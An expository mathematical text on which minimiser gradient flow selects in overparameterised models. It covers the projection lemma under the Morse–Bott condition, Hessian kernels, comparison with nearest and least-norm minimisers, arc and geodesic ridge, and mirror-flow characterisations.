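Conservation is exact only under gradient flow. Finite steps and random batches break it, and Nguyen and Montúfar measured by how much in a small language model with six layers of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. In each attention head, the query and key matrices affect the model only through their product, as do the value and output matrices, so each pair has conserved quantities of the form UᵀU − VᵀV. They trained the model on a small collection of Shakespeare's text for 20,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent, with a step size of 0.01 and no weight decay.

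The sums UᵀU + VᵀV, which gradient flow does not conserve, served as a control. Many of the differences drifted less than the corresponding sums, most clearly for the queries and keys. For the values and outputs in two layers, this was true only during the first 5,000 steps. So even the few constraints the architecture places on the endpoint can weaken over a long training run.

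## What does the kernel of the Hessian determine?

For most models Φ has no exact formula, but at the points of Γ its first derivative does have one, and it depends only on the Hessian. Li and colleagues proved that under the Morse–Bott condition, at every point p of Γ,

DΦ(p) = P,

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the kernel of ∇²L(p). P splits a vector into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it, keeps the first and drops the second. If gradient flow starts at a small displacement δ from p, it therefore ends at

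Φ(p + δ) = p + Pδ + an error of order ‖δ‖².

### The proof

Under the Morse–Bott condition, the kernel of the Hessian at p is the tangent space of Γ at p. Every vector is the sum of a tangent vector and a normal vector, so it is enough to work out how DΦ(p) acts on each.

Any vector v tangent to Γ at p is the velocity w′(0) of a smooth curve w(s) in Γ with w(0) = p. Φ fixes every point of Γ, so Φ(w(s)) = w(s). Differentiating at s = 0 gives DΦ(p)v = v, so DΦ(p) maps every tangent vector to itself.

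For normal vectors, the starting point is the identity DΦ(w)∇L(w) = 0, which holds because Φ is constant along trajectories. At p itself the identity is useless, since ∇L(p) = 0. So we apply it at a nearby point p + su, where u is any vector and s is small. Write H for ∇²L(p). The gradient at the nearby point is sHu plus a remainder that shrinks faster than s. Dividing the identity by s gives

DΦ(p + su)(Hu + a term that tends to 0) = 0.

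DΦ is continuous near Γ, so letting s go to zero gives DΦ(p)Hu = 0 for every u. Because H is symmetric, the vectors Hu fill the orthogonal complement of its kernel, which is the normal space of Γ at p. DΦ(p) therefore sends every normal vector to zero, which completes the proof.

Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, include another expression for the same derivative:

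DΦ(p) = lim e^(−tH) as t → ∞.

Near p, the displacement δ obeys dδ/dt ≈ −Hδ. To this order, its components along eigenvectors of H with positive eigenvalues decay to zero and its components in the kernel stay fixed, as in linear regression. This argument alone is heuristic, because it differentiates the flow at a finite time and then takes the limit, whereas DΦ is the derivative of the limit. The Morse–Bott condition ensures that the two agree.

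### What happens to a small displacement

For the squared loss, the Hessian on Γ has the same kernel as J. A displacement δ changes the training predictions by Jδ to first order, and only the normal part of δ contributes. The flow therefore undoes the normal part and keeps the rest. In terms of the pseudoinverse, P = I − J⁺J, and the flow changes the parameters by about −J⁺Jδ, which is the linear regression formula with J in place of X.

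In the two-parameter example, let p = (1, 1) and start the flow at (1.1, 1), so that δ = (0.1, 0). This displacement is the sum of a tangent part (0.05, −0.05), which the flow keeps, and a normal part (0.05, 0.05), which it undoes. The projection therefore predicts the endpoint (1.05, 0.95). The exact endpoint, calculated from c = 1.1² − 1² = 0.21, is about (1.054, 0.949).

The remaining error has two causes. For a start at (1 + s, 1), expanding the exact formula gives the endpoint

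(1 + s/2 + 3s²/8, 1 − s/2 − s²/8), up to terms of order s³.

One part of the quadratic term is (s²/8, s²/8), and it comes from the curvature of Γ. The predicted point lies on the tangent line, where ab = 1 − s²/4, and the true endpoint has to lie on the hyperbola. The other part, (s²/4, −s²/4), comes from the curvature of the fibre. The flow leaves (1.1, 1) in the direction −(1, 1.1) instead of −(1, 1), so b falls slightly more than a. Halving the displacement to 0.05 reduces the total error from about 0.0039 to 0.0010, a factor of four, as expected of a second-order error. (The second derivatives of Φ, which give this term in general, become important once gradient noise keeps pushing the parameters off Γ.)

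The point (1, 1) is special because the two weights are equal there. At (2, ½) the projection matrix is

P = (1/4.25) × [4, −1; −1, 0.25],

with the semicolon separating the rows. If we raise a by 0.1, the flow keeps about 94% of the increase in a. If we raise b by 0.1 instead, it keeps only 6% of the increase in b. The output ab changes four times as fast with b as with a at this point, so the flow corrects the output mostly by moving b.

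The projection is orthogonal because H is symmetric and all parameters have the same learning rate. If b's learning rate is twice a's, the tangent direction at (1, 1) is still (1, −1), but the direction that the flow erases becomes (1, 2). From (1.1, 1), the first-order prediction is now about (1.067, 0.933). The loss, Γ and the Hessian kernel are unchanged, but the flow selects a different minimiser. The kernel determines which directions survive, but how a displacement splits into surviving and erased parts also depends on the learning rates.

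### Directions that the training data leave free

In linear regression the first-order statement is exact at any distance, and the component of w₀ in ker X never changes during training. In Musat's addition example, the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1). Training starts at (0, 1), whose kernel component is (−0.5, 0.5), and ends at the correct solution (1, 1) plus this component. For the input (5, 2) the kernel component contributes −2.5 + 1 = −1.5, so the model predicts 5.5 instead of 7. For the input (3, 3) it contributes nothing, and the prediction is correct. In general, the kernel component affects a prediction only through the part of the input outside the span of the training inputs.

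A similar test works for nonlinear models, to first order. The prediction at a new input x changes by ∇f(p; x) · Pδ, where the gradient is with respect to the parameters. If ∇f(p; x) is a linear combination of the gradients at the training examples, this change is zero. Otherwise, some direction in the kernel changes the prediction at x without changing any of the training predictions.

*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) illustrates this with a quadratic with three parameters fitted to two points. If the points are at x = 0 and x = 1, the only change that still fits both is adding a multiple of x(x − 1). Adding 0.1 times this polynomial leaves both training predictions unchanged, lowers the prediction at x = ½ by 0.025, and raises the prediction at x = 3 by 0.6. The data therefore determine the curve much better between the two points than far outside them.

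Their method uses such directions to estimate how uncertain a trained network is. It draws parameter vectors from a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters, with a covariance proportional to P, and measures how much the predictions vary. In the linearised model, the variance is zero at the training inputs and positive at any new input whose gradient is not a linear combination of the training gradients. The method scales to image models with 28 million parameters.

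Suppose we add independent normal noise with a small variance σ² to every parameter of a network at p and then run gradient flow again. By the lemma, the endpoints are, to first order, normally distributed with mean p and covariance σ²P. This is the same distribution as above, so the method approximates the spread of minimisers that retraining from nearby starts would select.

The guarantee about training inputs is exact only for the linearised model. In the two-parameter example, a step from (1, 1) along the kernel to (1.5, 0.5) changes ab from 1 to 0.75. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the method's developers, extends the construction to curved surfaces of parameters that give the same outputs on the data. It attributes the poor fit of the Laplace approximation, a common alternative, to a mismatch between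 the approximating distribution and these surfaces.

Some kernel directions change the parameters without changing the function the model computes. If the two-parameter model predicts abx for an input x, moving along Γ keeps ab = 1, so every prediction stays the same. Other kernel directions can change the function in ways the training data do not rule out. The Hessian of the training loss is zero along both kinds, so it cannot distinguish them.

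### Away from the manifold

The lemma describes DΦ only at the points of Γ. Elsewhere in the basin, DΦ(w) still maps every displacement to a tangent vector of Γ at the endpoint, but it may also stretch or shrink it. For the two-parameter example, differentiating the exact formula gives

DΦ(w) = t∞t₀ᵀ / ‖t∞‖²,

where t₀ = (a₀, −b₀) at the start and t∞ = (a∞, −b∞) at the endpoint. On Γ the two vectors coincide and the matrix is the projection. From (3, 3) the flow ends at (1, 1), so t₀ = 3t∞ and DΦ is three times the projection. A start at (3.1, 3) therefore ends at about (1.162, 0.861), roughly three times as far from (1, 1) as the endpoint from (1.1, 1). From (0.1, 0.1) the derivative is only a tenth of the projection, and nearby starts end much closer together than they began. A matrix with eigenvalue 3 or 0.1 is not a projection, because applying a projection twice has the same effect as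 applying it once.

The Hessian also changes away from Γ. At (3, 3) its eigenvalues are 26 along (1, 1) and −8 along (1, −1), so it has no kernel, even though moving along (1, −1) still leaves the output unchanged to first order. The Gauss–Newton matrix JᵀJ does have (1, −1) in its kernel. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) show in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that, for any symmetry, a direction that leaves the function unchanged always lies in the Gauss–Newton kernel, but is guaranteed to lie in the Hessian kernel only where the gradient is zero.

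### Degenerate minima

The lemma also needs the Morse–Bott condition. Let L(x, y) = y⁴/4, whose minima form the line y = 0. The flow leaves x alone and obeys dy/dt = −y³, so

y(t) = y₀ / √(1 + 2y₀²t).

The y component tends to zero, so Φ(x, y) = (x, 0), and the derivative of Φ is the projection onto the x-axis. The Hessian's only nonzero entry, 3y², vanishes on this axis, so its kernel there is the whole plane. Projecting onto the kernel would leave every displacement unchanged, but the flow removes the y component.

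The first half of the proof still works, because Φ fixes every point of the line. The second half fails because H = 0, so Hu = 0 for every u, which gives no information about the normal direction. The exponential formula fails too. Since e^(−tH) is the identity at every t, the derivative of y(t) with respect to y₀ at y₀ = 0 is 1 at every finite time, but the derivative of the limit is 0.

Rebjock and Boumal's equivalence implies that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality also fails here. The quantity ½‖∇L‖² = y⁶/2 is only 2y² times the loss, and this factor tends to zero near the line. The flow still converges to the line, but y shrinks like 1/√(2t) instead of exponentially. Going from y = 1 to y = 0.01 takes about 5,000 units of time, compared with about 4.6 for the loss y²/2.

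A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian may mean that the minima extend along its eigenvector, or that the loss rises more slowly than quadratically in that direction. In the second case, the kernel includes a direction in which the flow does not preserve its starting position.

### Near-zero eigenvalues in trained networks

An exact kernel is an idealisation. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) found that the Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks form a large bulk around zero, plus a few large outliers. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a power law. A power law has no natural gap between "zero" and "positive" eigenvalues.

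Whether a small eigenvalue can be treated as zero depends on how long training lasts. Over time t, gradient flow multiplies a displacement from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about e^(−λt). With a step size of 0.01, 100,000 steps correspond to t = 1,000. By then, a component with λ = 0.01 has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000, while one with λ = 0.00001 has shrunk by only 1%. The second direction behaves like part of the kernel over this period, although much longer training would shrink the component along it to nearly zero.

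A shortage of data can explain at most part of the bulk. With D parameters and n constraints, the Gauss–Newton matrix has at least D − n zero eigenvalues, but Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even for the expected loss over the whole data distribution. Arjevani attributes the bulk to symmetry. Near a trained network there is often a more symmetric configuration whose Hessian has a large exact kernel and many repeated eigenvalues. Moving back to the trained network breaks the symmetry and splits the repeated eigenvalues into clusters. In one regression problem, some of these clusters are close to zero but positive, so treating them as part of the kernel would be wrong in the long run.

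Kühn and Rosenow tracked Hessian eigenvalues as they moved away from zero in a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, at weights that fit its targets exactly. With linear neurons, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues are zero. The researchers then gradually changed the activation into a ReLU by reducing its slope for negative inputs from 1 to 1 − ε. Only 20 eigenvalues stay at zero for every ε, one for each hidden neuron, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The other 380 grow in proportion to ε² at first, and all but three remain small even at ε = 1. Almost the whole kernel of the linear network therefore becomes weakly curved directions, and gradient flow on the ReLU network would slowly remove displacements along them.

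They also trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after rescaling the inputs so that only 100 input directions had substantial variance. For comparison, they made a linear network by removing the ReLUs and keeping the trained weights. The linear network has 900 directions of high curvature, and the leading 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors of the ReLU network cover about 95% of them. The hundreds of thousands of remaining eigenvectors must therefore lie almost entirely among the linear network's flat directions.

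Their count of 409,980 flat directions in the linear network includes both kinds of kernel direction. Of these, 383,232 leave the function unchanged for every input. The other 26,748, about 7%, change it only along input directions that barely vary in the data. If the ReLU network is similar, most of what gradient flow keeps of a random displacement makes little difference to any prediction. But this is a small network with a test accuracy of 53%, and rescaling the inputs made the separation between high and low curvature sharper than it was with the original variances.

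The evidence is much thinner for large language models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text. It found very large negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on that text, and the projection lemma does not apply there. The model's training data are unknown, and the paper describes the result as only indicative. Numerical precision also limits the method, which multiplies the Hessian by test vectors with typical errors of about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training. Errors of this size can make it impossible to distinguish an exact zero from the small positive eigenvalues that determine what a long training run would erase.

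## Is the selected minimiser the nearest one, or the one of least norm?

Gradient flow always moves in the direction of steepest descent, so it is tempting to think that it ends at the minimiser closest to its start. It is also often described as finding the solution with the smallest weights. Both descriptions are correct for some linear models, and both can fail for nonlinear ones. For a given start w₀, there are three points of Γ to compare:

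- the flow's endpoint, Φ(w₀)
- the nearest minimiser, which has the smallest Euclidean distance from w₀
- the least-norm minimiser, which has the smallest distance from the origin.

The nearest and least-norm minimisers are limits of penalised training. Anchored ridge adds λ‖w − w₀‖² to the loss, and ordinary ridge adds λ‖w‖². Suppose that w_λ minimises the loss with the anchored penalty, and let p be any point of Γ. Since L(p) = 0,

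L(w_λ) + λ‖w_λ − w₀‖² ≤ λ‖p − w₀‖².

So w_λ is never farther from w₀ than p is, and its loss goes to zero as λ does. Any limit as λ → 0 therefore lies on Γ and is at least as close to w₀ as every other minimiser. If we replace w₀ with the origin, the penalty becomes ordinary ridge, and any limit is a least-norm minimiser.

At the nearest minimiser p, the displacement p − w₀ is perpendicular to Γ. It therefore lies in the row space of J(p), the span of the gradients of the n training predictions. With r = F − y for the errors, the flow's displacement is

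Φ(w₀) − w₀ = −∫ J(w(t))ᵀ r(t) dt,

which adds up vectors from the row spaces along the whole path. If the row space stays the same during training, the total lies in it too. If the row space turns, the total usually has a component along Γ.

### Linear models

In linear regression the row space is the span of the inputs at every w, so the flow's displacement Φ(w₀) − w₀ lies in that span. Any other exact fit is Φ(w₀) + v for some nonzero v in ker X, which is perpendicular to the displacement. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from w₀ to that fit is ‖Φ(w₀) − w₀‖² + ‖v‖², so the flow's endpoint is the minimiser nearest to w₀.

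The least-norm minimiser is X⁺y. The flow ends there only if w₀ has no component in ker X, as when w₀ = 0. In Musat's addition example, the flow from (0, 1) ends at (0.5, 1.5). Ridge regression anchored at (0, 1) reaches the same point as its penalty goes to zero, while ordinary ridge regression reaches (1, 1). With a start at zero, all three give (1, 1).

Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, show that anchored ridge still has the right limit if we add any non-negative quadratic function of X(w − w₀) to the penalty. The vector X(w − w₀) equals y − Xw₀ at every point of Γ, so the extra term has the same value at every minimiser.

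The selected minimiser can still be the nearest one when the Jacobian changes during training. A generalised linear model predicts φ(w · x), where φ is a strictly increasing function. The gradient of a prediction is φ′(w · x)x, so changing w can change its length but not its direction. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) proved in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* that if the slope of φ stays between two positive constants, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to exactly the nearest minimiser.

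### Near agreement in the lazy regime

In the lazy regime, a model stays close to its linearisation around initialisation, so the row space of its Jacobian barely changes. Very wide networks can behave this way, but width is not essential. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that multiplying the output by a large factor makes essentially any model lazy, provided its output is close to zero at initialisation.

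If the two-parameter model predicts sab instead of ab, the minima satisfy ab = 1/s. From (2, 0), the flow and the nearest-point rule both raise b by about 1/(2s). The flow raises a by about 1/(16s²), while the nearest-point rule raises a by about 1/(8s²). The second increase is twice the first because the displacement to the nearest point follows the final direction of the Jacobian, while the flow averages the directions along its path. The two endpoints differ by about 1/(8s) of the distance travelled, which is a little over 1% for s = 10.

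For a general model, let P be the projection onto the tangent space of Γ at the endpoint, and suppose that J differs from its final value by at most δ along the path. The final row space contributes nothing after projection by P, so only the change in J matters. If the singular values of J are at least α, the errors decay at least as fast as e^(−α²t), and therefore

‖P(Φ(w₀) − w₀)‖ ≤ δ‖r(0)‖/α².

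When this bound is small, the displacement is almost perpendicular to Γ. If the flow also travels a short distance compared with the scale on which Γ bends, its endpoint is close to the nearest minimiser.

### How much farther than necessary does the flow travel?

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's main bounds apply to a wider class of models. They assume that the singular values of J stay between α and β in a ball around the start. For gradient flow, the argument is short. The norm of the errors changes at the rate −‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖, which is at most −α‖Jᵀr‖, and ‖Jᵀr‖ is the speed of the flow. The path is therefore at most ‖r(0)‖/α long. Moving the parameters by one unit changes the vector of predictions by at most β, so every exact fit is at least ‖r(0)‖/β away. Together these give

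length of the path ≤ (β/α) × distance to the nearest minimiser.

For gradient descent with finite steps, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a factor of 4β/α when J also varies little enough within the ball, and improve it to β/α for smaller steps.

In the original two-parameter example, the condition holds with α = 1 and β = 3 in a ball of radius 1 around the starting point (2, 0). The bound therefore allows a path up to three times as long as the distance to the nearest minimiser. That distance is 0.487, and the actual path is about 0.490 long.

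A minimiser can be almost as close to w₀ as the nearest one without being close to the nearest one, so a bound on distance from w₀ only weakly constrains which minimiser is selected. If Γ is flat and the nearest minimiser is at distance d from w₀, a minimiser only 1% farther from w₀ can be 0.14d from the nearest one. The factor β/α also doesn't measure how badly the nearest-point rule fails, since the rule is exact in linear regression however large β/α is.

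The proof is shorter still for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality with constant μ. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant M, the initial loss is at most M/2 times the squared distance to Γ. Substituting this into the earlier length bound √(2E/μ) shows that the path is at most √κ times as long as the shortest distance to Γ, where κ = M/μ. In *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019) credit this result for gradient flow to earlier work and prove a bound of the same order for gradient descent, improving on Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's factor of order κ. For quadratic losses, they get a factor of order √(log κ) at most. When κ = 1,000,000, √κ is 1,000 and √(log κ) is about 3.7. However, the PŁ inequality alone can't guarantee a nearly direct path, because they also construct PŁ losses whose paths, in high enough dimension,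 are longer than the shortest distance by a factor of at least about κ^(1/4), up to logarithms.

The evidence from networks is limited. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with a squared loss and plotted the error against the distance from initialisation. For most of training the plot was nearly straight, as their theory suggests. When the error had fallen to 20% of its initial value, the output layer had moved by 25% of its initial norm with 500 examples and by 50% with 5,000. They used Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, and did not locate the nearest minimiser for comparison.

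### Three rules, three answers

In the two-parameter example, the minimiser nearest to (2, 0) minimises (a − 2)² + 1/a². Setting the derivative to zero gives a³(a − 2) = 1, so a is about 2.107. The table compares the rules from four starting points. Ordinary ridge has two equally good limits, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the table lists the one on the branch the flow reaches.

| Start | Flow's endpoint | Nearest minimiser | Least norm |
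|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2.058, 0.486) | (2.107, 0.475) | (1, 1) |
| (4, 1) | (3.882, 0.258) | (3.952, 0.253) | (1, 1) |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (2.618, 0.382) or (0.382, 2.618) | (1, 1) |

From (2, 0), the flow's endpoint is only 0.6% farther from the start than the nearest minimiser is, but the gap between these two points is about a tenth of the distance the flow travels. The least-norm minimiser is much farther from the start, at a distance of 1.41. Starting at exactly zero doesn't make the three rules agree here, because the origin is a saddle point and the flow never leaves it.

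Which minimiser has the least norm also depends on how we parametrise the model. Among all pairs with ab = p, the smallest value of a² + b² is 2|p|, so a squared penalty on the factors amounts to an absolute-value penalty on the product. Chou and colleagues describe a related effect for linear models whose weights are products of several parameters. When initialised near zero, the flow ends near the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which generally differs from the one with the smallest sum of squares.

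### Curved fibres

Whittle and colleagues explain geometrically why the flow and anchored ridge disagree. They define a "flow manifold" through w₀, which near Γ is the fibre of Φ containing w₀. (Their "output fibre" is something else, a set of parameters with the same training predictions. Γ is the one on which the predictions equal the targets.)

The fibre meets Γ at a right angle at the endpoint Φ(w₀). In a linear model the fibre is flat, so it contains the straight line from w₀ to Φ(w₀), and that line is perpendicular to Γ. If the fibre is curved, the line is usually not perpendicular to Γ. The gradient of the anchored ridge penalty, 2λ(w − w₀), is parallel to this line at Φ(w₀), so it then has a component along Γ.

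The flow's displacement from (2, 0) is (0.058, 0.486). Its component along the tangent to the hyperbola has length 0.055, about 11% of the total. After the flow arrives, the penalty therefore pushes the parameters along Γ, towards larger a. The loss is flat along Γ and does not oppose this drift, which continues until the line to w₀ is perpendicular to Γ, near (2.107, 0.475). A smaller λ slows the drift but does not bring the final point back to the flow's endpoint, so the bias remains as λ tends to zero.

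### Exceptions to the inequality

Theorem 3.1 of the same paper covers wide networks in the feature-learning regime. It assumes that the singular values of J stay between positive constants around Γ and along the trajectory. Under this assumption, the theorem states that the limit of anchored ridge always differs from the flow's endpoint. The proof in the appendix reaches only the weaker conclusion that, when J varies, the displacement "generically" has a component in ker J.

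The start (0.1, 0.1) shows why that qualification is needed. The squared distance from (t, t) to a point of the hyperbola with a + b = S is S² − 2tS + 2t² − 2. On the positive branch S is at least 2, so for t = 0.1 the distance is smallest at S = 2, which is the point (1, 1). The negative branch is farther away. J grows tenfold between (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 1), but its direction never changes, so the flow also ends at (1, 1).

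The paper illustrates the theorem with the same model as the example, though one could object that the model does not strictly meet the theorem's assumption, since a² + b² is unbounded along the hyperbola. The generalised linear models above are another exception to the argument from a varying J. With linearly independent inputs and a smooth φ, they satisfy the singular-value condition everywhere, though they have no hidden features to learn.

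We can find every exception in the two-parameter example. The two rules can agree only if the line from w₀ to the endpoint is tangent to the fibre there. When c = a² − b² is not zero, the fibre is one branch of a hyperbola, and a tangent line meets it only at the point of tangency. Agreement is therefore possible only if w₀ is already on Γ or satisfies a = b. These starts have zero area, so the two rules give different minimisers from almost every start, though the difference can be very small when the model is nearly lazy.

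The flow may not end at the nearest minimiser even when the line from its starting point to its endpoint is perpendicular to Γ. From (3, 3) the flow ends at (1, 1), and the line is perpendicular, but (1, 1) is 2.83 away and the nearest minimisers are 2.65 away. The distance from (3, 3) has a local maximum along Γ at (1, 1). Perpendicularity is necessary for the endpoint to be the nearest minimiser but not sufficient, although a proposition in the paper's appendix treats it as both.

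### Geodesic ridge and arc ridge

Whittle and colleagues then look for a penalty whose limit is the flow's endpoint. Their first proposal is geodesic ridge. For a parameter vector w, let w′ be the point on the flow manifold with the same training predictions as w. The penalty is the sum of two squared distances:

- from w₀ to w′, along the shortest path on which every step is a combination of the gradients of the training predictions
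- from w′ to w, along the set of parameters with those same training predictions.

In a linear model, both paths are straight and perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths sum to ‖w − w₀‖², the penalty in anchored ridge. In a nonlinear model, geodesic ridge follows the curved fibre, and its solution converges to the flow's endpoint as λ → 0.

The guarantee assumes that w′ exists and is unique, which the paper establishes only near the endpoint. It also relies on the bounds on the singular values of J. To check these bounds, Whittle and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, between 64 and 16,384 neurons wide, on 16 points of a sine curve. The smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ stayed away from zero throughout, though they call this evidence preliminary. Even if the bounds hold, computing geodesic distances in a large network is infeasible.

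Their practical substitute is arc ridge, the squared length s² of the path that training has taken so far. Its gradient with respect to the current endpoint has length 2s and points along the direction of travel, which is opposite to ∇L. The total gradient is therefore

(1 − 2λs/‖∇L‖) ∇L.

With arc ridge, training follows the original path more slowly and stops when 2λs = ‖∇L‖, where s is the length of the path so far. From (2, 0) with λ = 0.1, it stops near (2.053, 0.465), where the prediction is 0.955 instead of 1. As λ → 0, the stopping point approaches the flow's endpoint. Arc ridge removes the push along Γ by ending training early, and it only needs to store one number, s.

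This equivalence with early stopping assumes exact gradient flow. Finite steps and random batches can leave the fibre, and any zigzagging adds to s without bringing the model closer to a fit. Arc ridge also depends on the path taken, so it does not assign a single value to each w. The paper calls it minimax-optimal because geodesic ridge lies between the squared straight-line distance and s², and s² is the worst case. That argument would justify any upper bound in the same way, so it does not show that s² is a close approximation. (The paper's transfer-learning experiments test how well arc ridge predicts, which is a separate matter.)

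### Does geodesic ridge explain the selection?

Every point of Γ has the same training predictions, so w′ is the flow's endpoint Φ(w₀) for all of them. On Γ, geodesic ridge therefore equals a constant plus the squared distance along Γ from that endpoint, and is smallest there by construction. The simpler penalty ‖w − Φ(w₀)‖² has the same limit, and it clearly does not explain where the flow goes.

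Whittle and colleagues derive geodesic ridge from axioms, but one of the axioms already depends on which minimiser the flow selects. In the linear case, they require the penalty for changing the training predictions to depend only on the geometry given by JJᵀ, and to add up over changes that are perpendicular in that geometry. These requirements fix the penalty up to a scale factor. Separate axioms extend it to the remaining parameter directions, and one of them sets the extra penalty to zero at w′, which is defined by where the flow ends.

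The derivation is still useful when λ is not close to zero, as with noisy targets, because penalties with the same limit can then give different solutions and the axioms provide a reason to prefer one of them. However, the axioms do not help to predict the endpoint, because we must already know Φ(w₀) to evaluate geodesic ridge on Γ. In linear regression, anchored ridge does predict the endpoint, since we can write down ‖w − w₀‖² before training and minimise it over Γ without running the flow.

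## When does the flow minimise a function that can be written down?

For a nonlinear model, the exact fit that gradient flow reaches is usually not the one that minimises ‖w − w₀‖². For certain models, it minimises another function over the exact fits, and that function has a simple formula. For others, including a single ReLU neuron, researchers have proved that there is no such function.

Most of the positive results concern models that are linear in the input but not in the parameters. Such a model predicts β · x, where β = G(w) is a vector of d coefficients computed from the D parameters w. In the two-parameter example, β is the single number ab. The loss depends on w only through β, so we can write it as ℓ(β) = ½‖Xβ − y‖², where each row of X is one input. The coefficient vectors that fit the data exactly form a flat set, Xβ = y. We want to know which of them gradient flow on w selects.

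### Mirror flow and Bregman divergence

Let R be a smooth, strictly convex function of β. Mirror flow with potential R is the differential equation

d/dt ∇R(β) = −∇ℓ(β).

By the chain rule, this is the same as dβ/dt = −(∇²R(β))⁻¹∇ℓ(β), so the coefficients move slowly in directions where R is strongly curved. With R = ½‖β‖² we get ordinary gradient flow on β. With R = Σᵢ(βᵢ ln βᵢ − βᵢ), defined for positive coefficients, each coefficient moves at a speed proportional to its size.

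The Bregman divergence of R is

D_R(β, β′) = R(β) − R(β′) − ∇R(β′) · (β − β′),

the height of R at β above its tangent plane at β′. It is zero when β = β′ and positive otherwise. For R = ½‖β‖² it is half the squared distance, but in general D_R(β, β′) and D_R(β′, β) differ.

Suppose that mirror flow starts at β₀ and converges to an exact fit β∞. Then β∞ is the exact fit closest to β₀ as measured by D_R(β, β₀). Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, build on this result, which follows from the optimality conditions. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, a point that minimises D_R(β, β₀) subject to Xβ = y must satisfy

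Xβ = y and ∇R(β) − ∇R(β₀) = Xᵀν for some vector ν in R^n.

Since D_R is strictly convex in β and the constraints are linear, these conditions are also sufficient, and at most one point satisfies them. The endpoint β∞ satisfies the first by assumption. For the second, integrate the mirror flow over time:

∇R(β∞) − ∇R(β₀) = −Xᵀ ∫ (Xβ(t) − y) dt.

The right-hand side has the form Xᵀν, and we don't need to calculate ν. Under mirror flow, every change in ∇R(β) is a linear combination of the inputs, just as every change in the weights is in linear regression. The argument works for any loss that depends on β only through Xβ, but it requires predictions that are linear in β. Otherwise, the gradients of the predictions change direction during training and the integral no longer has the form Xᵀν.

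If ∇R(β₀) = 0, the divergence D_R(β, β₀) equals R(β) minus a constant, so the flow minimises R itself over the exact fits.

### Which models give a mirror flow?

Gradient flow on w moves the coefficients according to dβ/dt = −M∇ℓ(β), where M = J_G J_Gᵀ and J_G is the Jacobian of G. This is a mirror flow if, for some function R, M equals (∇²R(β))⁻¹ along the whole path. Two obstacles can prevent this.

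One is that different parameters can give the same β but a different M. In the two-parameter example, M = a² + b². The points (2, ½) and (1, 1) both have β = 1, but M is 4.25 at the first and 2 at the second. Here the conserved quantity c = a² − b² solves the problem. Since (a² + b²)² = c² + 4a²b², we have M = √(c² + 4β²), which depends only on β once the start has fixed c. If c is not zero, integrating 1/M gives R′(β) = ½ arcsinh(2β/|c|). (The data already fix β = 1 in this example, so R has nothing left to select.)

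The other obstacle arises only with two or more coefficients. A matrix H(β) can be the Hessian of a function only if ∂Hᵢⱼ/∂βₖ = ∂Hᵢₖ/∂βⱼ for all i, j and k, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* that most matrix functions fail this test, even one as simple as I + ββᵀ.

Li, Wang and colleagues give a condition that removes both obstacles. They call G a commuting parametrisation if

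∇²Gⱼ(w)∇Gᵢ(w) = ∇²Gᵢ(w)∇Gⱼ(w) for all i, j and w.

G is commuting if the Lie bracket of ∇Gᵢ and ∇Gⱼ is zero for every i and j, so moving along −∇Gᵢ and then along −∇Gⱼ leads to the same point as moving in the opposite order. If G is commuting and J_G has rank d everywhere, then, under a mild technical assumption, gradient flow on w gives a mirror flow on β. Its potential R depends on G and the starting parameters, but not on the data.

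The proof starts from the velocity of w, which is always a sum of the vectors ∇Gᵢ weighted by −∂ℓ/∂βᵢ. If the order of moves along these vectors doesn't matter, w(t) depends only on the total movement along each one, μᵢ(t) = −∫ ∂ℓ/∂βᵢ dt. The coefficients β are then a function of μ, and this function is the gradient of a convex function. Its inverse is also the gradient of a convex function, which we call R. So ∇R(β) = μ, and μ changes at the rate −∇ℓ(β), as mirror flow requires. At the start μ = 0, so ∇R(β₀) = 0 and the flow minimises R itself.

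The condition holds whenever each coefficient has its own separate parameters. It also holds for quadratic models βᵢ = ½wᵀAᵢw if the symmetric matrices Aᵢ commute. It fails for matrix factorisation, where the model is UUᵀ. Li and colleagues prove that, for some starting point and some loss that changes partway through training, gradient flow on this model is not a mirror flow with any potential.

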